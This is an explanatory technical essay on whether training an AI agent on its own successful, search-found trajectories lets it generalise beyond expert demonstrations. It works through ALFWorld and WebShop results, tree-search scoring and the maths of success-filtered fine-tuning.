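# Whether fine-tuning on self-generated successful trajectories lets a policy generalise beyond its expert demonstrations

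## The claim and the training loop behind it

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions and observing the result of each. Examples include a robot arm stacking cups and a language model navigating an online shop. Developers usually start by training a model to imitate recorded demonstrations from an expert. Many then add a second stage, in which the model attempts tasks by itself and trains on the attempts that succeed. Some researchers hold that this second stage lets an agent go beyond what its experts demonstrated. A more modest reading is that the agent only becomes more reliable at things it could already do.

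### One household task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household that an agent can play as a text game. The agent reads an instruction, such as "put a clean pan on the countertop", and a list of the furniture in the room. It then types commands to go to a cupboard, open it, take the pan, clean it and put it down. The opening description does not include the contents of the cupboards and drawers, so the agent often has to search.

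The *policy* is the model that chooses the next command. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(a | s) over actions a, where the state s consists of the instruction and every action and observation so far. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the last observation. An *expert demonstration* is a trajectory from an outside source for the policy to copy. People often supply these, but a program can too. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), the demonstrations for this same household come from handcoded plans that ship with the simulator. Replaying the plans and keeping the successful runs gave about 1,000 trajectories, averaging 17 actions each.

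*Behaviour cloning* is supervised training on such demonstrations. It minimises −Σ log π(a | s), summed over every state s and action a in the expert data. This makes the policy more likely to take the expert's actions in the expert's states, and it uses no score for success.

An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on how an attempt ends. In a task to put a clean pan on the countertop, an attempt scores 1 if a clean pan is there at the end and 0 otherwise, regardless of which cupboard the pan came from or how many drawers the agent opened first.

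### Why cloning falters

Suppose that in every demonstration the expert walks straight to the cupboard that holds the pan. In a new room, the cloned policy opens the wrong cupboard. No demonstration shows what to do next, so its next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from the states in the demonstrations.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how a policy's errors compound. A policy that errs with probability ε per step in the states an expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps, rather than the Tε one might hope for. The bound is quadratic because there are T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and a single mistake can cause errors at every later step. With an error rate of 1 percent and a task of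 17 steps, Tε is 0.17 mistakes per task and T²ε is about 2.9.

That is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss given above need not get worse as tasks get longer. Their result requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range and that the class of policies be able to represent the expert without being too complex. A success score between 0 and 1 meets the reward condition, so the result is directly relevant to text agents.

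The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that error can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system that naturally damps disturbances. This result applies to smooth, deterministic policies, and more elaborate ones can avoid the exponential growth. Two remedies are to carry out several predicted actions in a row (action chunking) or to choose each action from an earlier state. According to the theorems in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), both reduce the growth by the same amount.

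So T²ε shouldn't be taken as a forecast for a household agent that types commands, but the simpler problem of coverage remains. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cloned agent never observes what its own non-expert actions lead to, which limits its ability to recover from them. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (Attarian, Vyse and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that people can always record more demonstrations for robot arms, at some cost, but these may not cover the situations where the policy fails.

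One remedy is DAgger, proposed by Ross and colleagues, which lets the policy act and then asks the expert what it would have done in the states the policy reached. Shridhar and colleagues compared DAgger with plain cloning, using the same experts and the same number of episodes, and tested both agents in a visual version of the household. The cloned agent completed 6 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 5 percent in new ones, while the DAgger agent completed 19 and 10 percent. These figures are low by current standards, but the comparison is fair, and it suggests that practice in the policy's own states helps considerably. However, DAgger needs an expert to be available throughout training.

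### The loop

Training on one's own successes replaces the expert on call with a success test. The steps run as follows.

1. Clone the expert demonstrations. The result is the *base policy*.
2. Let the policy attempt training tasks, usually several times each, either by sampling actions from π or by searching over them.
3. Score each attempt with the outcome reward, keep the successes and discard the rest.
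4. Fine-tune the policy on the successful trajectories, with the same kind of loss as in cloning.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

Steps 2 to 4 make up *success-filtered fine-tuning*. Many papers call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), but others use RFT to mean reinforcement fine-tuning, which is a different method.

The loop can start only if some of the policy's attempts succeed. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) first tried a model that completed no bookings on a restaurant-booking website, and had to switch to a stronger one before it could collect any trajectories worth keeping. This is much of the reason for step 1, which uses a small set of demonstrations to train the policy so that at least a few of its attempts work.

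It also matters whose attempts go into step 2. If a stronger model makes them, the trajectories are further demonstrations, even after careful filtering. Zhang and colleagues group trajectories from stronger language models with human ones and judge that they bring only incremental gains, because the training signal stays static. A policy that improves by training on such data has copied a better teacher, which is no evidence that it can surpass its teachers. Trajectories from a tree search that the policy itself guides do count as self-generated, even though the search performs better than the policy would alone. The booking experiments of Putta and colleagues are one mixed case, because the agent produced its own trajectories but a more capable model, GPT-4-V, decided which of them had succeeded.

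The idea is older than language agents. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied a version called expert iteration to the board game Hex. A neural network learned to imitate the moves of a tree search, then guided the next round of search. It imitated the search in every sampled position, won or lost, so there was no success filter yet. Starting without any human games, the resulting player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) drew on expert iteration to train language models. The model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning goes into the training set if it ends in the right answer, and the cycle repeats. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, which samples many solutions to each mathematics or coding problem, filters them with a yes-or-no reward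 and fine-tunes on those that pass. Models trained this way improved more than models trained on human-written solutions, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

In each round of ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues fine-tune the original model instead of the one from the previous round. The two approaches performed about equally well on the training domain, but restarting from the original model gave much better results on other, held-out tasks. Repeated self-training can evidently make a model less general, and how much it does so depends partly on training choices like this one.

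### The claim

*MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, September 2025) makes the argument for agents most explicitly. The system first trains a policy to imitate a small set of demonstrations, then uses Monte Carlo tree search to collect successful trajectories for fine-tuning. The search tries several actions from the same state and concentrates on the promising ones. A further step, separate from the argument here, trains the policy to prefer better actions over worse ones.

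They claim that the search can find trajectories that are absent from the expert data, "enabling the policy to generalize beyond the constraints of the expert demonstrations". They also claim that fine-tuning on the successes trains the policy to achieve the task's goal rather than to resemble an expert, because the outcome reward checks whether a trajectory achieves the task. They illustrate the search with a request for a clean pan on the table. The expert takes a pan from the countertop, but an agent that finds another pan in a cupboard has done the job equally well.

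Both parts are plausible, but each leaves out a step. Training on a trajectory missing from the expert data shows generalisation only if it also changes what the policy does in situations that neither the expert nor the search has covered, and finding a second pan does not guarantee this. Xu and colleagues use the reward to select trajectories, then fine-tune on the successes with a loss of the same form as the one they use for cloning. The policy is therefore still imitating, but it imitates a selection of its own behaviour. That selection favours the goal, because it accepts a clumsy route that ends with a clean pan on the table and rejects a perfect copy of the expert's first ten moves that ends with a dirty one. Their reward also has a middle value, 0.5, for partly completed tasks. How closely this amounts to training for the task depends on how well the success test captures the task.

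### Four meanings of "beyond the demonstrations"

The phrase covers at least four different achievements.

1. A new route through a familiar task. The demonstrations show the pan coming from the countertop, and the policy fetches one from a cupboard. It need not succeed any more often than before.
2. More success on held-out tasks of the same kind. A held-out task is one that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. Putta and colleagues, for instance, divided 12,087 shopping tasks in one simulated web shop into 11,000 for training and 1,087 for testing. ALFWorld has a similar "seen" test set of 140 tasks, set in rooms from the training data but with the objects moved around.
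3. Success with new objects, scenes or websites. The "unseen" test set in ALFWorld has 134 tasks in rooms that never occur in training, with different furniture and layouts. Even here the six types of task stay the same, so a good score is evidence about new kitchens and says little about new kinds of chore.
4. Success on tasks the base policy never solved. This is the most demanding of the four, because the loop learns nothing directly from a task on which every attempt fails. Zelikman and colleagues ran into exactly this: improvement stopped once their model solved no new training problems. They got around it by showing the model the correct answer as a hint and asking for reasoning that led there.

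Evidence for one of these kinds of generalisation is weak evidence for the others. A policy could learn to fetch pans from every cupboard in its training kitchens and still fail in a new kitchen. It could also double its success rate in new kitchens just by no longer wasting steps, without solving any task it previously couldn't. The pan example from Xu and colleagues illustrates a new route, but their word "generalize" suggests held-out tasks or new scenes, and a hurried reader may well think it means the policy can solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

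### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Whether a policy has "never solved" a task depends on how many times it has tried, so researchers report both *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The two can differ widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a code-writing model that solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 percent with 100.

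Making exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed. The fraction is thus the share of possible selections that contain no success.

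Say an agent tries the pan task 10 times and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵, gives an estimate that is biased low. In this example it gives about 0.67.

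At large k, pass@k measures *coverage*, the share of tasks that a policy solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage can fall even as pass@1 rises. For example, a base policy that succeeds one time in ten on each of two tasks has a pass@1 of 10 percent, and with 50 attempts at each task it will almost certainly solve both. If fine-tuning then raises its success rate to nine in ten on one task and lowers it to zero on the other, its pass@1 rises to 45 percent but its coverage falls by half.

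A base policy that fails a task 100 times in a row may still be able to do it. A policy with a 3 percent chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty, so running 1,000 attempts may reveal successes that the first 100 missed.

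## How search finds solutions the demonstrations lack

Running more attempts is an inefficient way to find rare successes, because no attempt uses what earlier ones found. Tree search records what followed each action and uses that record to choose which actions to try next. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, distinguishes search that an agent runs while carrying out a user's task from search that developers run beforehand to produce training data. Only the second use changes the policy, and Xu and colleagues' claim depends on it.

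### One search in a kitchen

MCTS-EP builds a tree for each training task. The root is the initial state, each branch is an action, and each node is the state that action leads to. The search repeats four steps: selection, expansion, simulation and backup.

Selection starts at the root and moves down the tree. In each state s it takes the action with the highest score under the PUCT formula (short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees"):

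score(a) = Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √( N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average reward that has followed action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to a in s. N(s) counts the search's visits to s, and N(s, a) counts how often it took a there. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours actions that have led to high average reward, and the second favours actions that have a high probability under the policy but few visits.

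For example, suppose the instruction is to put a clean pan on the table. In the demonstrations the pan was on the countertop, so the policy gives probability 0.6 to going there, 0.3 to the cupboard and 0.1 to the drawer. But the only pan in this room is in the cupboard. Suppose also that c is 1 and the search has passed through this state nine times without earning any reward.

| Action | Visits so far | Q | Policy's probability | Score |
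|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the countertop | 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 × √(9/9) = 0.60 |
| Go to the cupboard | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 × √(9/2) = 0.64 |
| Go to the drawer | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × √(9/1) = 0.30 |

The search selects the cupboard by a narrow margin, although its probability is half the countertop's. If this visit ends in success, Q for the cupboard rises to 0.5 (one success in two visits) and its score rises to 1.05, compared with 0.63 for the countertop. The search will then keep returning to the cupboard.

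When selection reaches the edge of the tree, a language model called the critic scores how promising the state is. If the score passes a threshold, the search expands the tree by sampling some actions from the policy and adding each one as a new branch.

In the simulation step, the policy continues from the new state, always taking its most probable action, until the task ends or the attempt reaches a depth limit. The final state then receives the outcome reward of 1, 0.5 or 0.

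Backup then carries this reward up the path to the root. Every visit count on the path goes up by one, and each Q moves towards the new result by a fraction 1/N(s, a), which is how one updates a running average. A discount factor shrinks the reward a little at each step, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one. (The example above leaves the discount out.)

When the search ends, Xu and colleagues collect every successful path as training data. With a maximum depth of 10, a width of 3 and 3 simulations, the search for one household task took four minutes on two A100 GPUs and produced 87 trajectories for fine-tuning. But all 87 come from the same tree, so many probably share most of their actions. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the successful paths depart from the expert's route, though that is the most important number for their argument.

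Their own pan example is harder for the search than the one above, because the expert's pan is still on the countertop and the other pan is an alternative. The countertop therefore yields a reward on the first visit. With the same probabilities, PUCT would visit the countertop 29 times before trying the cupboard once. A search that runs a simulation from every new branch would find the second pan sooner. Still, PUCT selects for reward rather than novelty, so it should find new routes mainly where the expert's usual route fails.

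How soon the search tries something unusual also depends on what goes under the square root in PUCT. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues put only N(s) there, which is the more common version. Until an attempt earns a reward, this version spreads visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities, while the version above spreads them in proportion to their squares. In the kitchen, the search would first try the drawer after about 5 visits to the countertop with the appendix version, and after about 35 with the version above.

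### Search against repeated sampling

Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, and the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.3. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so a success takes about 169,000 independent attempts on average. If someone can reliably judge each action as soon as the policy takes it, and return to the previous state when it is wrong, each step takes 1/0.3 samples on average, or about 3.3, and all ten take about 33. With this kind of search, the expected number of samples grows linearly with the number of steps rather than exponentially.

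The judge can be imperfect. If it picks the right action nine times in ten, it will get all ten steps right 35 percent of the time, so about three searches should be enough. Most real tasks are more forgiving than this example, though. They often have more than one good route, and a household agent that opens the wrong cupboard loses only a step or two, so repeated sampling works better on them than it does in the example.

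Search helps most when a single wrong action can ruin the attempt. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2026) illustrates this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing a box against the wrong wall makes the puzzle unsolvable.

Djuhera and colleagues also compared search with sampling, using equal resources, in WebShop, the simulated shop that Putta and colleagues used. WebShop has a million products and eight kinds of action, according to *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026). Djuhera and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. They varied only how they generated the training attempts and tested every model without search.

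With ordinary sampling, the trained model succeeded on 70.3 percent of held-out tasks. Sampling twice as many attempts raised this to 72.1 percent, and four times as many to 72.8. Beam search, which sampled four actions per turn and kept the two best partial attempts, reached 85.3 percent with the same compute as sampling twice as many attempts.

Some of that gain came from the information in a simple progress score, which the beam search used to rank partial attempts. The score was based on milestones, such as reaching a product page, and on words shared with the instruction. When Djuhera and colleagues used the same score to choose among complete sampled attempts, success rose to 79.2 percent. So the score accounts for roughly 9 of the 15 points and the branching for about 6. The experiment is good evidence that search produces better training attempts for the same effort. But the training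 also used failed attempts, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a policy that learns from successes alone.

### Where search gets stuck

The figure of 33 samples assumes a way to judge each action, which a success test alone can't provide. Until some attempt earns a reward, every Q is zero and PUCT chooses actions using only the policy's probabilities and the visit counts. Playing on to the end many times, as the simulation step does, provides little guidance early in the search. Even after the correct first action, the policy in the ten-step example completes the other nine only once in about 51,000 tries.

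Djuhera and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem. When they ranked partial attempts by the task reward alone, beam search reached 75.9 percent in WebShop instead of 85.3, because nearly all partial attempts have a reward of zero. Continuing each one to the end and averaging the final rewards raised the result to 82.9 percent but took more computation. MCTS-EP's reward of 0.5 for partly completed tasks helps in a similar way, since it guides the search before the first full success.

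Search also can't try an action that the policy never samples. If the right action has a probability of 1 percent and the search samples three actions in a state, it will include the right one about 3 percent of the time. More samples help with unlikely actions, but not with those whose probability is practically zero. Fine-tuning on the successes can't teach these either, because they never appear in the data. In the text household, the prompt lists the candidate actions, so a search could try every one, but MCTS-EP expands only those that the policy samples.

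Widening the search can also make the trained model worse. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, Djuhera and colleagues widened the beam from 2 partial attempts to 30. The trained model's success rate fell from 60.7 to 45.1 percent, below the 48.7 percent it reached without search. They suggest that the selected attempts had moved too far from the policy's own behaviour for the training method to learn from them. They also note that at moderate widths, search mostly chooses among actions already plausible under the policy. Supervised fine-tuning handles unfamiliar data differently, so it may not suffer the same drop. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the most novel attempts make the best training data.

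Trying several actions from the same state requires a way to return to it. A simulated kitchen can be reset to an earlier state, but a payment or email sent through a live website usually can't be undone. Physical robots have the same problem. *HarnessPAI* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that knocks over a pot and cannot undo the mistake, and warns against assuming that real deployments allow resets.

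### Search on websites

Agent Q, a system by Putta and colleagues, applies Monte Carlo tree search to web pages. Each node holds the current page and the agent's earlier actions. A website has no fixed list of moves, so the language model proposes several actions at each node. The same base model then acts as a critic and ranks them by repeatedly picking the most useful action from those left. This ranking guides the search before any attempt has succeeded.

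Agent Q uses the UCB1 formula to balance actions that have worked against those it has rarely tried. The formula's exploration term is c · √( log N(s) / (1 + N(s′)) ), where N counts visits to a state and s′ is the state that the action leads to. Unlike PUCT, UCB1 leaves out the policy's probabilities, so an unlikely action gets the same bonus as a likely one tried equally often, provided the model proposes it. The policy then continues until the task ends, and the attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure.

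In WebShop, Putta and colleagues noticed that one of their trained agents nearly always chose from the first page of search results, although it could have opened the next page. Their starting model succeeded on 28.6 percent of held-out shopping tasks. Fine-tuning it on successful attempts raised this to only 31.3 percent, whereas adding tree search to the original model at test time raised it to 48.4 percent, close to the human average of 50. The model could evidently reach many purchases that it usually missed. But the search, as Putta and colleagues describe it, learns from the shop's own success score, so 48.4 percent is probably closer to a pass@k than to a pass@1.

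The other test was the live restaurant-booking site OpenTable, where a task takes 13.9 steps on average, about twice as many as in WebShop. Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, completed 18.6 percent of bookings. One round of fine-tuning on 600 successful trajectories raised that to 67.2 percent. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of alternatives to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Success reached 71.8 percent when the pairs were whole attempts and 75.2 percent when they were single actions from the search tree. It reached 81.7 percent when the critic's rankings also helped decide which action was better. Adding search at test time raised the final model's success rate to 95.4 percent.

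Success-filtered fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement on this site. However, Putta and colleagues didn't first clone any booking demonstrations, so the jump from 18.6 to 67.2 percent shows a general model adapting to an unfamiliar site rather than a policy going beyond its experts. The later 3.4-point gain from branching may also have little to do with new solutions. Putta and colleagues attribute it to finer credit assignment, since comparing two actions on the same page shows more precisely where an attempt went wrong.

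They also point out that search on live sites involves many mistakes, some hard to reverse. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *WebSynthesis*, avoid this by searching inside a world model, a language model they trained to predict the next page from the current page and an action. The search can then back up as often as needed without touching a real site. A separate model, GPT-4, scores the steps, and the high-scoring paths become training data.

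The search tree also supplies examples of recovering from mistakes, which clean demonstrations rarely contain. Gao and colleagues create these by joining a failed branch to a successful one with an explicit step back. On WebArena, a set of websites built for testing agents, a policy fine-tuned only on the successful paths completed 5.97 percent of tasks, and adding the recoveries raised this to 9.70 percent. Those percentages match 8 and 13 tasks out of 134, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the earlier point that cloned policies falter once they leave the states the expert visited.

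When the search runs inside a world model, a route that works on the predicted pages may fail on the real ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors compound over several predicted steps, and that websites are too varied and changeable to model reliably.

### Successes from programs

A program that directs the policy can also produce new successes. In *HarnessPAI*, a coding agent writes a program that locates the objects, works out the geometry and calls the robot's learned policy for delicate parts such as grasping. The program stays fixed during each run. Between runs, the coding agent studies the failures, helped by a second model that watches the videos, and revises the program. These trials use environments that can be reset. Once the program works reliably, the team uses the program's successful runs as fine-tuning data for altered scenes that have no demonstrations, such as when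 two objects have swapped places.

This method lets the program make movements that the policy would not have proposed. One robot policy more than doubled its success rate on altered scenes this way. But GPT-5.6-sol wrote the code that finds the object and plans the approach, so these trajectories are closer to new demonstrations than to the policy's own successes.

### What Xu and colleagues proved and measured

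Xu and colleagues support MCTS-EP with a theorem as well as experiments. The theorem states that, if the loss function l is strongly convex,

E[ l(s, π_mcts) ] ≤ E[ l(s, π_θ) ].

A strongly convex function curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, like a bowl with no flat parts. Here π_θ is the language model's policy, and π_mcts is the policy of choosing actions with the help of the search. The search should do no worse on average than the policy that guides it.

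The inequality doesn't cover held-out tasks or the policy that the claim is about, which has trained on the search's successes and acts without searching. The proof also treats the search as a mixture of the policy and a search that ignores the policy, then sets the policy's share to zero after the first iteration, but the actual algorithm keeps the policy's probabilities in the PUCT formula throughout. At best, the theorem supports the first step of the argument, that search makes better choices than the policy alone.

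Xu and colleagues again use DPO for preference training, with pairs of actions from the search tree. They test the trained policy directly. The full method completed 92 percent of tasks in the text version of ALFWorld and 87 percent in the visual version, and it earned an average reward of 0.81 in WebShop. They also trained versions with individual parts removed to see what each part contributed.

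| Training data | Visual ALFWorld: success | Visual ALFWorld: average steps | WebShop: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 53% | not compared here | 0.61 |
| Demonstrations and search successes | 87% | 11.8 | 0.68 |
| Demonstrations, search successes and DPO | 87% | 9.9 | 0.81 |

In the household tasks, the search successes account for the whole rise in the success rate, and DPO only makes the attempts shorter. The success rates for the six types of task are consistent with a test set of 60 tasks, of which the three versions completed 32, 52 and 52. That would be a small test set, but a gain of 20 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

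On WebShop, by contrast, the search successes add 0.07 and DPO adds 0.13, so most of the improvement came from comparing good actions with bad ones. The starting score of 0.61 is also a little uncertain, because it is identical to one that Xu and colleagues list among their baselines for Llama 3 8B trained on demonstrations, while their own text model is Llama 3.1 8B. If they reused the older score, part of the 0.07 gain could come from the newer model.

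The gain in the household environment is much clearer, but its cause is still unclear. Compared with the expert-only policy, the policy trained on search successes had more data, more training, and practice in states that its own actions had led to. Any of these could have helped even if search had found no new routes. DAgger, for example, gained from practice in states reached by its own actions in the same environment.

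In simple pick-and-place tasks, the policy's average completed attempt took 4.8 steps after training on expert data alone and 10.3 after the search successes were added. The average also rose in the other five types of task. This suggests that the policy had started to complete tasks that need a longer search, perhaps because it had learned to keep looking after a wrong guess. It could have learned that from attempts that open two wrong cupboards and then finish exactly as the expert would.

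A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of novelty. It would use only training tasks on which the search had found both successes that repeat the expert's route, apart from wasted steps, and successes that take a different route, such as fetching the other pan. Without this restriction, the new routes would come mostly from rooms where the usual route fails, so the two sets of data would differ in difficulty as well as novelty. One copy of the base policy would train on the repeated routes and another on the new ones, with equal numbers of trajectories, similar lengths and the same amount of training. A third copy would get the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations.

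All three policies would then attempt tasks in unfamiliar rooms, including some where the expert's usual place is empty. If the first two did equally well, the benefit would come from extra data and practice. If the policy trained on new routes did better, that would be direct evidence that solutions missing from the demonstrations help a policy generalise. The amount by which either outperformed the third would show how much fresh successes add beyond longer training.

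## What fine-tuning on successes does to a policy

A short calculation shows how far fine-tuning on successful trajectories should move the policy towards a newly found route on a task it has practised. It gives no reason to expect progress on unseen tasks, so gains there need a separate explanation.

### The update rule

Let π_old(τ) be the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ before training, and R(τ) the outcome reward, 1 or 0. If a developer samples many attempts and discards the failures, trajectory τ makes up this share of what remains:

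p⁺(τ) = π_old(τ) · R(τ) / J_old

Here J_old is the policy's overall success rate, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Fine-tuning then minimises −Σ p⁺(τ) log π(τ), the cross-entropy between the kept data and the policy. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, so a policy flexible enough to match any distribution ends up at π_new = p⁺. Each trajectory's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the success-only loss in this form and notes that STaR and ReST-EM follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning this way treats a false positive, a failed attempt that passes the success test, like any other success.

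Suppose a household robot tries to fetch a pan from a crowded countertop in 90 percent of attempts and from a cupboard in the other 10 percent. Its gripper sometimes slips, so the countertop route succeeds 50 percent of the time and the cupboard route 90 percent. Because the same route can now succeed or fail, R in the rule becomes each route's success rate. The countertop's weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the cupboard's is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing each by their sum gives new shares of 83 and 17 percent.

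| | Countertop share | Cupboard share | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 54% |
| After one round | 83% | 17% | 57% |
| After two rounds | 74% | 26% | 61% |
| After five rounds | 32% | 68% | 77% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of cupboard to countertop attempts by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the cupboard route becomes the more common one in the fourth round. The gain in success rate from one round equals the variance of the success rates across routes, divided by the current success rate. If all the routes a policy uses work equally well, the filter changes nothing.

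If the policy gives a route zero probability, fine-tuning leaves it at zero, because zero times any reward is zero. A rare route can also drop to zero by chance. With 20 attempts, there is a 15 percent chance that none is a successful trip to the cupboard. A policy that fit that data exactly would never go to the cupboard again, even though that is the better route.

Pooling the data from all rounds reduces this risk, because a success found once stays in the data. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, starts each round of fine-tuning from the same base model and adds the new successes to the old ones. Pooling also makes the policy change more slowly. In the pan example, with 100 attempts per round, the shares after two rounds would be 78 and 22 percent instead of 74 and 26.

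### Why the loss is a lower bound on expected reward

Xu and colleagues claim that fine-tuning on successes trains the policy to achieve the goal rather than to resemble an expert. Qin and Springenberg (2025) provide some mathematical support for this in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Building on older results from robot learning, they show that the supervised loss on filtered data gives a lower bound on the expected reward, which is the quantity reinforcement learning maximises.

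Write J(π) for the expected reward of a new policy π, and u(τ) for the ratio π(τ)/π_old(τ). Averaging over attempts by the old policy gives

J(π) = E_old[ u(τ) · R(τ) ].

For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting this gives

J(π) ≥ E_old[ R(τ) · (1 + log π(τ) − log π_old(τ)) ] = constant + J_old · E₊[ log π(τ) ],

where E₊ is the average over the kept successes. Only the last term depends on the new policy, and it is the fine-tuning objective. Before training u is 1 everywhere, so the two sides are equal. Any change that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the true success rate to at least the same level. In the pan example, the bound guarantees 55.1 percent after one round and the true figure is 56.7.

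*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound without the constant. For a language model, that version is true but uninformative, because the log of a probability is never positive and a success rate is never negative.

The first equation also assumes that the old policy could have produced every trajectory the new policy can produce. The inequality would hold without this assumption, since rewards are never negative and trajectories the old policy could not produce could only add to J. But those trajectories add nothing to the bound, so maximising it does not steer the new policy towards them.

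The bound also loosens as the policy moves away from its starting point. A robot that always used the cupboard would succeed 90 percent of the time, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because the policy gives zero probability to the countertop successes in the data. The loss therefore keeps the policy using a worse route as long as that route sometimes works. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, one that gives a reward half the time and one that always does. A policy that starts by pulling each equally often ends up pulling the better one two times in three, and more training on the same data doesn't change that.

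Their remedy weights each success by q(τ)/π_old(τ), where q is a slightly outdated copy of the policy being trained. As the policy comes to favour the better lever, successes with that lever count for more, and the policy eventually pulls only that lever. In competition mathematics, the weights raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 exam from 56.7 to 66.7 percent, or three more problems out of 30. The training solutions came from Google's Gemini, so this experiment shows better use of demonstrations but does not test the weights on a model's own successes.

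The second part of Xu and colleagues' claim is partly right. Fine-tuning a policy on its own successes raises expected reward, at least at first and on the tasks in the training data. But the improvement is slow and incomplete, because the policy learns to take each successful route as often as it appeared among its successes, instead of learning to take the best one.

### Where gains on unseen tasks come from

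The analysis so far doesn't apply to a kitchen the policy has never entered. Suppose the policy were a lookup table with a separate row of action probabilities for every state. Kim and Barke (2026) use such a policy in the small experiments in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*. It writes strings of four symbols and has 40 states, with three adjustable numbers for each. Fine-tuning it on successes changes only the rows for states visited in those successes. Since a state includes the instruction and everything observed so far, nearly every state in a new kitchen would have a row that fine-tuning hadn't changed. A lookup table could therefore follow the update rule exactly and gain nothing on unseen tasks.

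Generalisation therefore has to come from parameters that many states share. A simple model shows how. Let the policy score each action a in state s by w_a · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features, such as "the last place searched was empty", and w_a is a list of learned weights for that action. The policy then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. One training step of size η on a successful action a in state s changes the score of a in some other state s′ by

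η · (1 − π(a | s)) · φ(s) · φ(s′).

The last product measures how much the two states have in common, and it is zero for a lookup table. For a policy with the feature above, fine-tuning on a success that followed an empty countertop in one kitchen makes the same next action more likely after an empty countertop in another. A neural network learns its own features, but much the same reasoning applies for a small training step.

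The middle factor offers some support for the idea that new solutions are especially valuable. It is 0.05 for an action the policy already gives 95 percent probability, and 0.9, or 18 times as large, for an action at 10 percent. Training on a successful trajectory that the policy rarely produces should therefore change its behaviour elsewhere more than training on another copy of a familiar one.

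But the formula reinforces unhelpful habits just as well as useful ones. If the pan was in cupboard 3 in most successful attempts, the policy may learn to open cupboard 3 even in kitchens where the pan is elsewhere. A developer can't predict from the update rule or the bound which habit the network will learn. The first part of Xu and colleagues' claim, that new trajectories let the policy generalise, thus depends on the network's features and the variety of training tasks, and only tests on held-out tasks can settle it.

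### Imitating a better sampler

With tree search, the policy and the search together produce each attempt τ with probability q(τ). The same derivation then gives a new policy proportional to q(τ) · R(τ), so fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the successes of a better sampler than itself.

Search can make this much faster. If it makes the robot try the countertop and the cupboard equally often, the kept successes split 0.25 to 0.45 between them. After one round, the cupboard's share is 64 percent and overall success is 76 percent. Reaching those levels without search takes nearly five rounds.

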